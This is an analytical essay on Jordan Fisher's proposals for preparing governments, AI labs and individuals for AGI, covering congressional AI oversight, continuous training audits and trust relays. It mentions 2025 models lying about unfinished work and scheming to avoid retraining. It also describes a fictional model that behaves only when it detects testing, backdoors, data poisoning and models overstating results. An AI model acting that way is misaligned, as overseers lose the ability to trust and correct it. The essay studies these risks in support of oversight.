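# Jordan Fisher on how governments, AI labs and individuals should prepare for AGI

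## Who Jordan Fisher is, and why Fisher says preparation cannot wait

Jordan Fisher is an entrepreneur and AI researcher who has written and spoken about how society should prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task a human can, including designing better AI. Fisher holds a doctorate in computational fluid dynamics, the computer simulation of moving liquids and gases, and co-founded Standard AI, whose computer-vision systems let shoppers leave a store without stopping at a till. An undated profile, Qwoted's *Jordan Fisher*, lists the Circle K chain among the company's customers and mentions earlier work in securities regulation and video games. In 2025 the startup accelerator Y Combinator said Fisher led an alignment research team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The views below are Fisher's, not Anthropic's.

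Most of these views appear in two works from 2025. In *Liberty by Design*, a short book dated 10 May, Fisher (2025) asks how democracy must change if machines are to do the work of government. On 17 June Fisher gave a talk to startup founders, and Y Combinator (2025) published the recording, *Ask These Questions Before Starting An AI Startup*, on 7 October. The book's tone is confident and often angry, but Fisher opens the talk by admitting to being more confused than ever before.

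### The question the book asks

The longer web edition of *Liberty by Design* separates governance from alignment research, which is about making an AI do what people want even when it is smarter than they are, and from AI policy, which is about rules and incentives that make companies and countries build AI carefully. Fisher calls both important but leaves them to others. The book is about what comes afterwards, when safe and obedient machines run companies, government agencies and armies, and citizens need some way to influence institutions that no longer depend on them.

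Fisher therefore assumes, "optimistically", that researchers will solve alignment, but notes that the models of 2025 often lied about work they could not finish and that some schemed to avoid retraining. The word "alignment" also covers two goals, doing good and obeying the user, which conflict when a user asks for something harmful. Obedience worries Fisher because an AI that reliably carries out orders will carry out a tyrant's orders too. A breakthrough in alignment could therefore make matters worse if it came before new controls on leaders. Fisher compares this to Rome giving Caesar an army to conquer Gaul, with little more than a norm to stop him from marching it home.

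The assumption still looked optimistic in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI better than all humans at all cognitive tasks) and was not clearly on track to get one, as Fortune (2026) reported. Hubinger also put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. This does not undermine Fisher's warning that even the good outcome would be dangerous. It is a bigger problem for Fisher's remedies, because several of them use AI to inspect other AI, which helps only if people can trust the AI doing the inspecting.

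### Why Fisher expects progress to speed up

Fisher measures an AI's ability by its "horizon", the length of task it can handle. Around 2015 the hard problems were things a person does at a glance, such as recognising a cat, and engineers had to label millions of pictures by hand to train a machine on them. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could write small pieces of code that might take a person a few seconds. Two years later, models routinely finished programming tasks that would take a person half an hour, often at ten times the speed, and AI wrote more than 80 percent of Fisher's code. Newer models can handle tasks that would take a person well over half an hour.

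Fisher credits a change in training. The early chatbots learned mostly by reading the internet, which gave them knowledge without practice, much as someone can read every book about car engines and still be unable to build one. Reinforcement learning added the practice, with the model attempting a task millions of times and keeping what works. Its developers don't need to know how to solve the task, as long as they can tell a good result from a bad one.

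Fisher thinks practice also explains why AI passes through human level so quickly. For decades, programs that played the board game Go were weak amateurs. In 2016 AlphaGo, which had played millions of games against itself, beat the champion Lee Sedol. By Fisher's reckoning, Go programs had spent less than a year at roughly human strength. A machine is slow to learn the concepts of a field, but once it has them, it can run many copies of itself at high speed and practice more than any person could in a lifetime. A machine that performs like a child or an amateur is therefore a poor guide to how much time remains. In 2025 Fisher expected the same jump in robotics, medicine, law and accounting within a few years.

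Go is an easy case, though, because a game ends in a win or a loss and a computer can play another at almost no cost. Feedback on a legal strategy or a new medicine is slow and disputed. Fisher answers that developers can train an AI to provide the feedback, much as a coach can improve an athlete without ever having been as good as the athlete. How well this works outside games and code is unsettled, and much of the timetable depends on it.

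Programming matters most to the argument because AI is itself software. Once AI writes software better than any person, its makers will ask it to write better AI, and the improved version will be better at the same job. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. Fisher wrote in 2025 that many AI companies had publicly made it their goal and expected to reach it within two or three years. Fisher concedes that no one knows how fast the loop would run, and a slower one would give society more time to put safeguards in place.

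Money would then speed up the loop. Today even a rich company runs out of qualified researchers to hire. When AI can do the research, the company can pay for more copies of the AI instead, and Fisher expects the world's wealth to turn into research labour almost instantly. That claim is too strong even by the book's own account, because every copy needs compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI, and Fisher writes in a later chapter that compute will be scarce at any given time. Data centres and power plants take time to build.

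The evidence from late 2026 gives only partial support to the idea that AI is about to improve itself. In October the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 reached 2 percent. Their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weaker evidence of invention. A single task can't show how far away AI is from improving itself, but this one suggests that the rapid progress in writing code does not bring the ability to find new research ideas.

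### Why the order of events matters

Fisher argues that people can't build AGI, then make it safe, then work out how to live with it if all three problems arrive within a few years of each other. By the time they reach the last problem, they may have lost the means to solve it. Fisher thinks taking the problems one at a time was reasonable fifty years ago, and that five years ago it was perhaps fair to work on safety alone.

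Fisher argues that safeguards have to be in place before automation, while the people who want them still have leverage. An AI researcher can influence how a company builds its models because the company needs researchers. A government employee can object to a policy because the government needs employees, and a voter can remove a leader because the officials who run the state will respect the result. Automation weakens each of these positions, so the same law might be easy to pass before it and impossible to pass afterward, which Fisher calls path dependence.

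Societies usually learn to govern themselves by making mistakes and correcting them, and Fisher accepts that this has worked well for thousands of years. But Fisher fears that an automated dictatorship would be a mistake nobody could correct. The argument depends on when institutions can run without their citizens, because that is when citizens lose their leverage. A ministry or an army might not reach that point until many years after AGI arrives. Fisher expects this gap to be short, because companies must automate to stay competitive, governments fear foreign rivals, and voters like cheap and efficient public services. Those pressures are real, but we can't infer from them how long the gap will be. If it lasted a decade or two, there would be time for the trial and error that Fisher thinks we are about to lose.

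### Guardrails that depend on people

Constitutions, laws, courts and audits are explicit, written guardrails. Fisher argues that much of what restrains the powerful is unwritten and exists only because institutions are made up of people who can refuse, quit, talk or blow the whistle. The book lists about thirty of these implicit guardrails.

Fisher's example of refusal, the most dramatic case, is the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov. In the book, Petrov saves the world in 1983 by refusing to launch nuclear weapons. In fact, the decision to launch was not his. He judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false and did not report it as an attack. The real story arguably suits Fisher better, because Petrov was willing to depart from procedure, and a machine built to follow procedure exactly would have passed the warning on.

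Whistleblowing works partly by deterrence, since leaders who expect an employee to talk will often avoid breaking the law. The risk of people quitting also restrains leaders, because a company or army that disgusts its members will struggle to keep them. A fully automated organisation has no employees who might quit, and nothing in it will report wrongdoing unless someone designs it to.

Slow change also protects people, because it gives voters time to watch what a government does, form a view and remove it at the next election. If AI made society move ten times faster, a four-year presidential term would contain 40 years of change at today's pace, with the election still coming only at the end. An eighteen-month congressional inquiry would report after fifteen years' worth of events. The figure of ten is only an illustration, but the mismatch appears at any multiple well above one, as long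 as elections, courts and inquiries still move at human speed.

Even a brutal government needs its citizens to work as farmers, doctors and soldiers. Fisher points to the Khmer Rouge, which killed nearly a quarter of Cambodia's population, crippling its own ability to fight, and fell to a Vietnamese invasion. If machines did all the work, a dictator could neglect or kill the population without weakening the regime in this way.

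Written law depends on these habits more than it appears to. Fisher gives the example of speed limits, which legislators set when a police officer had to be on the spot to write a ticket, so most speeding went unpunished. Cameras now issue tickets automatically in many places, but the limits have not changed. Almost everyone breaks some law eventually, so a government able to enforce every law perfectly could pick any opponent and find an offence.

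Fisher sometimes overstates how reliable the human guardrails are. Fisher claims in the book that soldiers will rarely agree to fire on their own civilians, yet Chinese troops did so in Beijing in 1989, and police states have always found informers. Fisher grants that Stalin and Hitler captured the elites who might have restrained them. But the argument requires only that unreliable restraint be better than none. The restraint can also fail before everyone has left. In one of the book's short stories, an AI company worried about leaks divides up its researchers' work until only a handful of people can see the important parts. When a general demands an AI that never refuses an order, those few agree, and no one else in the company learns of the demand.

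### What Fisher says about dates

Fisher declines to forecast when AGI will arrive, saying that others cover the subject well and that any estimate would soon be out of date. He insists that there is not enough time, whether AGI is two years away or ten. In the book's glossary, he calls AGI a "fuzzy" term but makes one narrower prediction, that superhuman coding was likely within a year, perhaps two. The two-year period ends in May 2027. In one of the book's stories, superintelligence arrives in late 2027, but Fisher presents it as fiction and says events will not go that way.

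Fisher was more definite in the talk. According to Summify's machine-generated summary, *Ask These Questions Before Starting An AI Startup*, Fisher told founders to plan two years ahead instead of the usual six months, because AGI was extremely likely within the next few years. This planning advice does not commit Fisher to AGI by June 2027.

At the end of 2026, forecasts of when AGI would arrive still differed widely. In an undated interview transcribed in StationLM's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman called it extremely clear that AGI will come within a couple of years, though with uneven abilities. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who unlike Brockman has no AI product to sell, would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away earlier in 2026. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel predicted that AI would match the best human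 AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Later that month, in a debate Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

Erdil's median is fourteen years away, which is outside the range Fisher had in mind. But a one-in-five chance of a much earlier arrival would still justify a good deal of preparation, especially if it is cheap and reversible. Expensive measures are harder to defend without a view on dates. Fisher accepts this, writing that a proposal that is bad on one timeline may be good on another. Fisher asks readers who reject an idea because they expect slower progress to say so explicitly and to state the risk they are accepting.

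### Would a pause help?

Pause AI, a political movement, wants a temporary halt to AI development to give safeguards time to catch up. Fisher treats this as a good-faith position and praises the movement's members for bringing the public into the debate. Fisher also notes that countries have shown restraint before, over nuclear weapons, human cloning and human gene editing.

Fisher nonetheless expects a pause to delay AGI, not prevent it. China might carry on, and in 2025 Fisher estimated that it was only months behind the United States. Chips also get cheaper every year, so after a few years' pause a small state or even a hobbyist could work towards AGI unnoticed. To stop them, governments would have to monitor every citizen's computing, which would create the surveillance state the book warns against. Fisher also thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons fails, because chips are made from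 sand, which is easier to find than uranium, and because companies need AI, unlike bombs, to stay competitive.

Supporters of a pause can answer much of this from Fisher's own premises. If safeguards must come before automation, and a slower loop gives society more time to build them, then a delay of several years would be very valuable. Advanced chips are scarce, even if sand is plentiful. Fisher explains in the glossary that only TSMC, in Taiwan, could make the best AI chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML that rivals might need decades to copy. Inspectors could watch a few factories and the largest data centres without checking personal laptops, at least until cheap hardware caught up. The problem of China remains, as does Fisher's worry that heavy restrictions would drive the work into secret military programmes. Both are better reasons to want a pause that rival governments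 agree to and can verify than to reject a pause.

Anthropic provided a small test of pausing alone when it put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He said no incident had prompted it, and smaller-scale research continued. The company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. In December the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That estimate seems to support Fisher's doubts about a pause that rivals ignore, but it doesn't show what a pause by all of them would achieve.

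## What Fisher asks of government: AI for Congress and the courts, to match the president's

Fisher's proposals for government respond to his fear that a president could one day run the whole executive branch without needing anyone's cooperation. AI would replace the people who can now refuse, quit or talk. In chapter 4 of *Liberty by Design*, an automated FBI can fabricate evidence against millions of opponents, an automated justice department can prosecute them, and the intelligence agencies can read every text message and email to find ways to pressure them. Governments can already do this to a few people at a time. The cost of skilled labour keeps them from doing it to more, and AI would make that labour cheap.

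Fisher also thinks automation would make dictatorship pay better. Today's dictators tend to rule poor countries, because talented people leave or stop trying, and a rich American lives as well as Kim Jong Un without fearing a coup. In an automated economy, one person could own everything and be richer than anyone in a free society. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to take over a state, suggests that someone who did so would most plausibly start out wanting much less power than that. Besides money, they might be motivated by ideology or by a belief that holding back would lead to catastrophe.

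### Compute under one command

Fisher imagines that each of America's 340 million people has needs that a single GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI, could meet. A free country would then spread 340 million GPUs across homework, business software, medical research and much else. A dictator with the same number could use all of them to develop weapons, including new viruses for which only the inner circle had the vaccine. To keep up, the free country would have to centralize control of its own GPUs, which would give its leaders the means to become dictators themselves.

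The book's example is North Korea, which Fisher says can generate about 10 gigawatts, enough to run millions of GPUs. He says the United States has 100 times as much energy. If the regime covered the whole country in solar panels, it could generate 3,800 gigawatts, three times what the United States has now.

The arithmetic is mostly right. At about a kilowatt per GPU, 10 gigawatts would run about 10 million GPUs. The two comparisons imply American capacity of 1,000 and nearly 1,300 gigawatts, which is close enough. North Korea covers about 120,000 square kilometres, so 3,800 gigawatts is 32 watts per square metre, roughly what a good solar panel there would average over day and night.

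The assumptions are much weaker. If North Korea had 10 million GPUs and the United States had 340 million, the United States could match North Korea by setting aside 3 percent of its own, roughly the share of its economy that it already spends on its military. The solar figure requires panels on every mountain, field and street in North Korea, an area equal to little more than 1 percent of the United States. North Korea would also need chips to use the 3,800 gigawatts. That much power could run 3.8 billion GPUs, which at $30,000 each, a typical price for a leading chip in 2025, would cost about as much as the whole world produces in a year. In one of Fisher's own stories, foreign governments steal the code for superintelligence but can't run it at scale because the big data centres are all in America.

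The argument works better for China, whose economy is large enough that the share of compute each side commits could decide the contest. But even a dictator there could not commit all the country's compute, since surveillance and the economy need some of it. Democracies have redirected whole industries in wartime. Fisher acknowledges this but worries more about the years before a war, when voters see no threat and have no reason to give up their chips.

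### What Congress and the courts would get

Fisher expects the executive branch to automate first. In April 2025 Google announced it would supply its best AI for Top Secret work in air-gapped data centres, which have no connection to outside networks. Neither Congress nor Google would be able to see what the government did with it. Fisher accepts that such deployments may be necessary, but objects that nobody was strengthening oversight at the same time.

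Fisher wants every member of Congress to have AI as strong as the executive's best, and Congress as a whole to have as much compute as the executive. Fisher wants both guarantees written into law, which Congress could do because it controls federal spending. Congress's AI would then read, minute by minute, every input to the executive's AI, every output, and every chain of thought (the working notes a model writes before it answers).

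Fisher's model is the Inspector General Act of 1978, which placed independent inspectors inside federal agencies to report wrongdoing to Congress. In Fisher's account, the Act's weakness is that it left the hiring and managing of inspectors to the executive, because Congress has no means of doing either. President Trump showed the danger in January 2025 by dismissing more than a dozen of them. AI inspectors would need no managers, and both branches could vet them for impartiality. But Fisher overlooks the Government Accountability Office, which would be an obvious home for the new inspectors because it already audits federal agencies, answers to Congress and has thousands of staff.

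If the AI found a violation, Congress could stop paying for the executive's compute. Fisher says this has to happen fast, because a month's delay might allow the equivalent of years of subversion at machine speed.

The AI would also have to abide by the Constitution as the courts interpret it. Soldiers and federal employees must refuse unconstitutional orders, even from the president, and Fisher wants any AI the government uses to do the same. Fisher also says it must be unconstitutional to build a human-level AI without this restraint. That would probably take an amendment, since the Constitution mostly limits governments and rarely restricts what private companies may build. An ordinary law about what the government buys would be far easier to pass.

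Fisher says least about the courts, discussing them in a few paragraphs at the end of the chapter on proposals. There, Fisher argues that the courts and Congress should get AI before the executive does, and gives the details in a story.

### A president in 2030

The story, in chapter 7, is about a president whom almost everyone hates. On his first day he orders the AI that runs the FBI to investigate his political opponents and "do whatever it takes" to make a case. The AI refuses, as Fisher's fictional Constitutional AI Bill of 2027 requires, and replies that using the FBI for political aims is illegal.

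So the president lies to the AI, telling it that Susan McSusan, his opponent in the 2028 election, is a terrorist working with an enemy, and it agrees to investigate. The order looks lawful, so the Constitutional AI Bill no longer helps. But under the Congressional Supercheck Bill of 2026, every request goes to an AI that Congress controls. This AI shows nothing to any human unless it finds something suspicious, which keeps secrets from hundreds of politicians. It flags the order as unusual but not illegal, and a small subcommittee of senators reviews the order.

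The senators approve 10 billion tokens for a closer watch. A token is a word or part of a word, so 10 billion would fill tens of thousands of books. In the story, they cost about $10,000. The money comes from the Co-Equal Intelligence Bill of 2027, which gives Congress the same token budget as the executive. If the FBI's AI uses many more tokens on the case, Congress's AI will ask to use more too.

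Meanwhile the president has help from North Korea, whose AI is as capable as America's. It secretly runs real businesses in the United States and plants records of bribery in them and in McSusan's email. The FBI's AI finds the records and recommends prosecution. None of the named laws catches this, but the courts do. Within minutes, a human judge holds a hearing, with an AI assigned to defend McSusan. Every automated company keeps a log of what its AI read and did, and the defending AI uses these logs to show that the companies' actions don't follow from the information they had, so somebody outside must have been steering them. Congress's AI asks for a bigger budget to find out who, and North Korea warns the president to back off.

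The president now needs an AI that will obey him. The Trusted AI Bill of 2026 requires Congress to approve any AI the government uses, much as the Senate confirms cabinet members. Developers can qualify by using AIs that Congress already trusts, by publishing everything so that Congress can repeat the training, or by having Congress clear the people involved and audit their work. North Korea publishes everything, but its new model obeys the Constitution only when it detects signs that Congress is testing it. Such deception is plausible. Davidson and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them.

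At this point the scheme nearly fails. North Korea launches a huge cyberattack, and Congress votes to move compute to the executive for defence, which leaves too little for the audit. A million citizens then pool their own guaranteed compute and find the hidden behaviour. Fisher presents the story as a success, but Congress gives up its equal share in the first emergency. It also never uses its power to cut off the executive's compute, and the president is still in office at the end.

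### Regulation, the military and China

Fisher distrusts direct federal control of AI for the same reason. Rules about national parks or river pollution do not help a government seize power, but control of AI would. Fisher does not oppose all regulation and asks readers to judge each rule by its likely result. In one scenario in the book, mass unemployment leads Washington to restrict AI in private companies while automating the government and the army. Voters might welcome that because they would keep their jobs and pay lower taxes.

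Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who sees the risk differently, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that the government should be able to block the release of a powerful model if outside tests show unacceptable danger from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. A president could abuse that power to punish a company, so Amodei would limit it to those four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. The proposal is compatible with most of what Fisher says, because a tyrant would gain much less from being able to block a model than from being able to run one.

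Fisher wants the United States to modernise its armed forces and stay the dominant military power, because foreign rivals are not slowing down and automated weapons should be cheaper and better than the soldiers and hardware they replace. The armed forces cost more than $800 billion a year, which makes them a very attractive customer, and the danger is that AI companies will feel pressure to sell them systems that never refuse an order. Fisher wants oversight introduced along with the weapons, since few politicians would dare to ask for it once a war had begun.

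This leaves open what should happen if oversight falls behind. Elsewhere in the book, Fisher says Congress and the courts should get their AI first. But if the race with China is "existential", as he says, a president can always argue that the army can't wait for them. Fisher also wants the country to keep looking for ways to de-escalate, but the book offers few details beyond sharing the benefits of AI so widely that even dictators would do better by cooperating.

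Those benefits depend on a great deal of energy, which Fisher proposes to get from solar panels on the moon. He estimates that the moon receives 10 million gigawatts of sunlight, 10,000 times the most energy any nation could produce. That ratio fits what America generates now. But Fisher also estimates that North Korea could generate 3,800 gigawatts if it were covered in solar panels. The moon's sunlight is only about 2,600 times that, and the ratio would be far lower for a large country. A lunar power industry would also come much too late to help with the next few years.

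Fisher would leave the president in sole command of the automated executive and add oversight. Davidson and colleagues would divide the command, either by putting different weapons under different officers or by requiring several people to approve an order to a large force. They also suggest, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. Amodei wants to ban all domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. A rule like that is easier to check than obedience to the whole Constitution.

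### Who decides what the Constitution means?

Fisher's answer is the courts, but they usually rule months or years after an event, and an AI has to respond to an order in seconds. Federal courts also decline to give advisory opinions, so an AI that was unsure about an order couldn't ask a court first. The branches of government have disagreed for generations on some questions, such as when a president may use force without a vote in Congress. Whoever trains the AI would have to choose an interpretation. If it was wrong, every copy would make the same mistake at once, whereas human officials make different mistakes.

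Soldiers have a narrower duty than Fisher suggests. Under military law, they must presume that an order is lawful unless it is plainly illegal. An AI could follow the same rule, refusing plainly illegal orders and passing doubtful ones to a human, which is roughly what happens in the story. Amodei suggests giving this human role to a legal review panel or the courts, which could hold an "off switch" for autonomous weapons. Davidson and colleagues would design such a switch to work even if the AI has learned the wrong lesson from its training.

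### When one party holds both branches

This problem doesn't arise in the story because the president is unpopular with everyone. Real presidents usually have loyal supporters in Congress, and when their party holds the majority, it chairs the committees and decides what to investigate. A subcommittee run by the president's allies could read the warning about McSusan and do nothing. A subcommittee run by the opposing party could use its view of the executive's work to harass a president who had done nothing wrong.

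Davidson and colleagues deal with this more directly. They want people from several parties to have the same access to AI as the head of state or, where that is too dangerous, to see the logs of how others use it. Fisher's plan could easily include this, since it already calls for every member of Congress to have the best AI. A law could then let a minority of the subcommittee order a deeper investigation or send a warning to a court.

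### Could Congress really cut off the compute?

Congress controls spending, but it can't easily do so quickly. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that to reverse an executive decision, Congress must pass a bill through both chambers and present it to the president, who can veto it. Three years later, in *Bowsher v. Synar*, the court ruled that Congress could not give the head of its own audit office the power to carry out budget cuts. A button that let Congress, or its AI, suspend the president's compute would probably be unconstitutional for similar reasons.

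Congress could get round this by funding the compute for only a few weeks at a time. The money would then run out unless both chambers voted to renew it, and the president could not restore it with a veto. But presidents have kept soldiers and police at work through past government shutdowns, and would surely call the AI essential too. If the government owned its data centres, the machines could also keep running after the payments stopped. And by then the AI might be running air traffic control or defending the power grid, so Congress would hesitate to turn it off in the sort of crisis that a would-be dictator might create. A power to suspend only one agency's AI, or one kind of task, would be much easier to use.

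### Does equal compute give equal oversight?

Even with AI to match the president's, Congress would have to watch everything the executive does, while a plotter needs to hide only one thing. Fisher makes the same argument about dictatorships and free societies, and here it puts Congress at a disadvantage. Matching the executive's AI also doesn't account for help from abroad, which is how the president in the story gets so far. Davidson and colleagues see the same weakness in audits of AI companies, which may fail if the company's AI does far more research on hiding a secret loyalty than the auditors can do on finding it.

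The number of alerts people can review would also limit the system. If the executive's AI took a billion actions a day and Congress's AI wrongly flagged one in a million, senators would receive a thousand false alarms daily. They could ask the AI to be more selective, but then they would depend even more on its judgement. The chain of thought may also help less than Fisher hopes, because a model's written reasoning may omit some of what shaped its answer.

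The proposal would still have value if it didn't put Congress and the courts on equal terms with the president. Inspectors who read a complete record would catch careless abuses, and officials who knew about the record would be more cautious. Presidents also have a recognised right to keep some advice confidential, and a sealed AI that reports only suspected violations would intrude on that right less than a committee would.

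### What Congress has considered

Some real bills resemble parts of Fisher's plan. At a House hearing in June 2025, lawmakers discussed the No Adversarial AI Act, which would stop the federal government from using Chinese and Russian models (U.S. Congress, 2025). It shares a purpose with the fictional Trusted AI Bill but restricts models by country of origin, so it would do nothing about a hidden loyalty in an American one. In 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act in response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, according to the newsletter *AI #161 Part 2*. As these sources describe them, the bills cover which AI the government may use and how, and neither would give Congress a live view of the executive's AI or enough compute to match it.

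In Fisher's story, Congress passes the Supercheck and Trusted AI bills in 2026 and the other two in 2027. Legislatures seldom move that fast. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* notes that SB 53, California's fairly light AI transparency law, passed in September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Fisher is asking Congress for much more, and a president would have to sign the bills.

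## What Fisher asks of AI labs: continuous audits, begun while people still build the models

Congress can vet the government's AI only if it can learn how a company built that AI, and AI companies have strong reasons to keep this secret. Fisher explores those reasons in "The Prompt of Power", the short story that makes up chapter 5 of *Liberty by Design*. He says the future will almost surely turn out differently from the story.

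The narrators work at a leading lab whose AI has begun to improve itself. Researchers have mostly solved alignment, and the AI might find a major breakthrough every week, each simple enough to write on a napkin. Any of the hundreds of people who check its work could sell ideas worth billions of dollars to a rival and wipe out the lab's six-month lead. Some labs consider firing their researchers but fear whistleblowers and a public backlash. The narrators' lab instead gives each researcher a narrow part of the work to review and tells them the race with China requires it.

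The lab also hides its progress from the public. Selling AGI would bring in a fortune but reveal how close superintelligence was, so the lab gives investors private demonstrations instead. The government finds out through the investors and soon becomes the lab's biggest customer. When the AI keeps refusing orders it considers unethical, a general warns the lab that he will hang its people for treason if a refusal ever gets a soldier killed. The few people able to retrain the model remove its ethical limits but keep it obedient. The government then runs the AI on sealed machines that the lab can't see into. It stages scandals about the heads of AI labs and uses them to take control of the industry. While the public enjoys new cures and almost free eggs, the government purges its opponents.

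In Fisher's story, hundreds of researchers and the investors know that the AI is improving itself, and none of them tells the public. That silence is harder to believe than the compartments. Fisher writes elsewhere in the book that some labs had already begun, for security, to restrict which technical staff could use their newest systems, so an employee who lost access would have no reason to be alarmed. The security problem is also real, and an audit that leaked the lab's secrets would make it worse.

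### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude. It wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government would not accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems.

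In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

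Fisher published the story in May 2025, before this dispute, and according to Y Combinator he worked at Anthropic that year. In both cases the customer wanted AI without limits set by its maker and used similar pressure to get it. But Anthropic refused openly and went to court, so the public learned what the government had asked for. In the story, only the handful of people who answer the general hear his question. The real dispute was also about what the government might do with Claude, while the general complains that the AI itself refuses orders.

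One company's refusal achieves little if a competitor will take the contract. The researchers in the story reassure themselves that the government is better off with their AI than with a careless rival's. That is a good reason to put the limits in law, as Fisher proposes with AI that must obey the Constitution, so that they bind every supplier.

### Why inspect the training?

Fisher has a worry similar to the appeals court's about a maker's influence. A company could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a secret signal. He argues that the government can't rule this out even if it holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the finished system.

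Testing alone isn't enough to rule out a backdoor, because there are too many possible signals to try. If the signal is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ possibilities, and a tester who tried a billion of them every second would need about ten million years. Researchers can also search the weights for traces of a backdoor, but they can't read weights the way they read ordinary program code.

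Fisher wants auditors to examine the data and procedures that produced the model. They would also have to make sure the lab wasn't secretly changing either one. Since an automated lab would have no employees to report such changes, he wants the audits to be continuous and to cover every part of training.

People couldn't do this alone, because developers train leading models on trillions of words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need about 76,000 years to get through ten trillion. Even an AI that read everything might miss a backdoor, because pieces of data that each look harmless can together teach a model something harmful. Fisher's story about the president in 2030 depends on this trick. Inspecting the training makes a backdoor harder to plant, but it can't prove that a model has none.

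### An auditor that forgets

Fisher proposes memory-free audits to protect trade secrets. An AI inspects the training and, if it finds no violation, keeps no record of what it read. Because the AI, unlike a human inspector, can forget a valuable idea it has seen, the lab in "The Prompt of Power" would lose its best excuse for keeping reviewers away from the important work.

In the Y Combinator talk, Fisher raised a broader idea with startup founders, that companies could agree to binding, ongoing audits by neutral AI. He worried that a small automated company has few employees who might object, so one person could do a lot of harm unnoticed. *Every AI Founder Should Be Asking These Questions* (2025), a machine-generated summary of the talk, describes auditors that enforce a company's commitments and delete the data if all is well. The book makes audits a condition of selling AI to the government,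 and the talk also presents them as a way for a young company to win customers, though the companies with the most to hide would be the least likely to volunteer.

An auditor that forgets what it has seen can miss violations. A lab might make a series of small changes that are each acceptable alone but together amount to a violation. It might also fail an early check, then repeatedly disguise the problem and try again, and the auditor would have no record of the earlier attempts. If someone later claimed that the auditor had missed a violation, there would be no evidence for an appeal.

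The best fix is to leave the records with the company. The auditor could keep a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file but reveals almost nothing about its contents. A court could then order the company to produce the originals and check them against the fingerprints. Automated companies in Fisher's 2030 story already keep logs, which would supply the company's half of this arrangement. The auditor could also keep a bare count of attempts and warnings, which would be enough to notice a pattern.

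Fisher doesn't say whose computers the auditor would run on. The lab could tamper with the auditor if it ran on the lab's own computers, but if the government owned them, the lab would have to trust officials not to copy what the auditor read. Sealed hardware that both sides had inspected might satisfy them, but somebody would have to build it before the audits could begin.

### The trust relay

An AI auditor needs vetting too, and an untrusted AI can't vouch for itself. Fisher therefore wants the chain of trust to start with models that people still build, because those people can object, resign or talk. Once society trusts the first AGIs, they can vet their successors, which can vet the next generation. Fisher calls this a trust relay. People have to start it before they finish automating the creation of AI. Fisher warned in 2025 that this deadline might come very soon, and that missing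 it might mean losing the opportunity forever.

The opportunity to begin audits while people still build the models probably won't close on a single day. People are gradually handing the work over to AI, starting with the code, and Epoch AI's test suggests that they still supply important ideas. Human witnesses will be able to vouch for less of the work with each new generation of models.

A more serious problem is that honest employees can testify only to what they did, such as not planting a backdoor. They can't promise that the model turned out as they intended. A relay that began with a deceptive model would pass its dishonesty along.

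The first auditor only has to be trustworthy at reading records and reporting violations, though, and people can test this by planting violations for it to find. They could also choose an older, weaker model that is less capable of elaborate deception. But a model much weaker than the one it audits will miss things, so the relay would work best if each auditor were only slightly weaker than the model it inspects.

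### Rival models as a cross-check

Because one bad link could ruin a relay, Fisher wants several independent labs to run their own relays and have each lab's AI audit all the others. This is possible because several organisations are close to AGI, which he considers extremely fortunate. He says the arrangement fails only if every relay breaks at the same time.

Suppose each generation has a 5 percent chance of having a lasting flaw that its auditor misses. After ten generations, a single chain would have about a 40 percent chance of carrying such a flaw. With three chains that failed independently, the chance that all three carried one would be about 6 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show why running several chains is appealing.

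Real labs are less independent than that. They train on much of the same internet text, use similar methods and hire from one another, so their models may share flaws. If there were also a 10 percent chance of a flaw common to every lab, adding more chains could never bring the risk below 10 percent. The cross-check should work much better against a backdoor, which one company plants for its own reasons and its rivals have strong reasons to expose. Catching shared flaws would require at least one auditor built with deliberately different data and methods, even if that made it less capable.

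The audits also need a rule for when the auditors disagree. If the majority decides, two compromised models can outvote an honest one. Fisher's claim that every chain must break holds only if a single alarm is enough to stop a release. But a lab could then use false alarms to delay a competitor. A sensible compromise would be to have a single alarm trigger a quick human review. Fisher's design allows for this, because an auditor that finds a violation keeps the evidence.

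### Models that suspect a test

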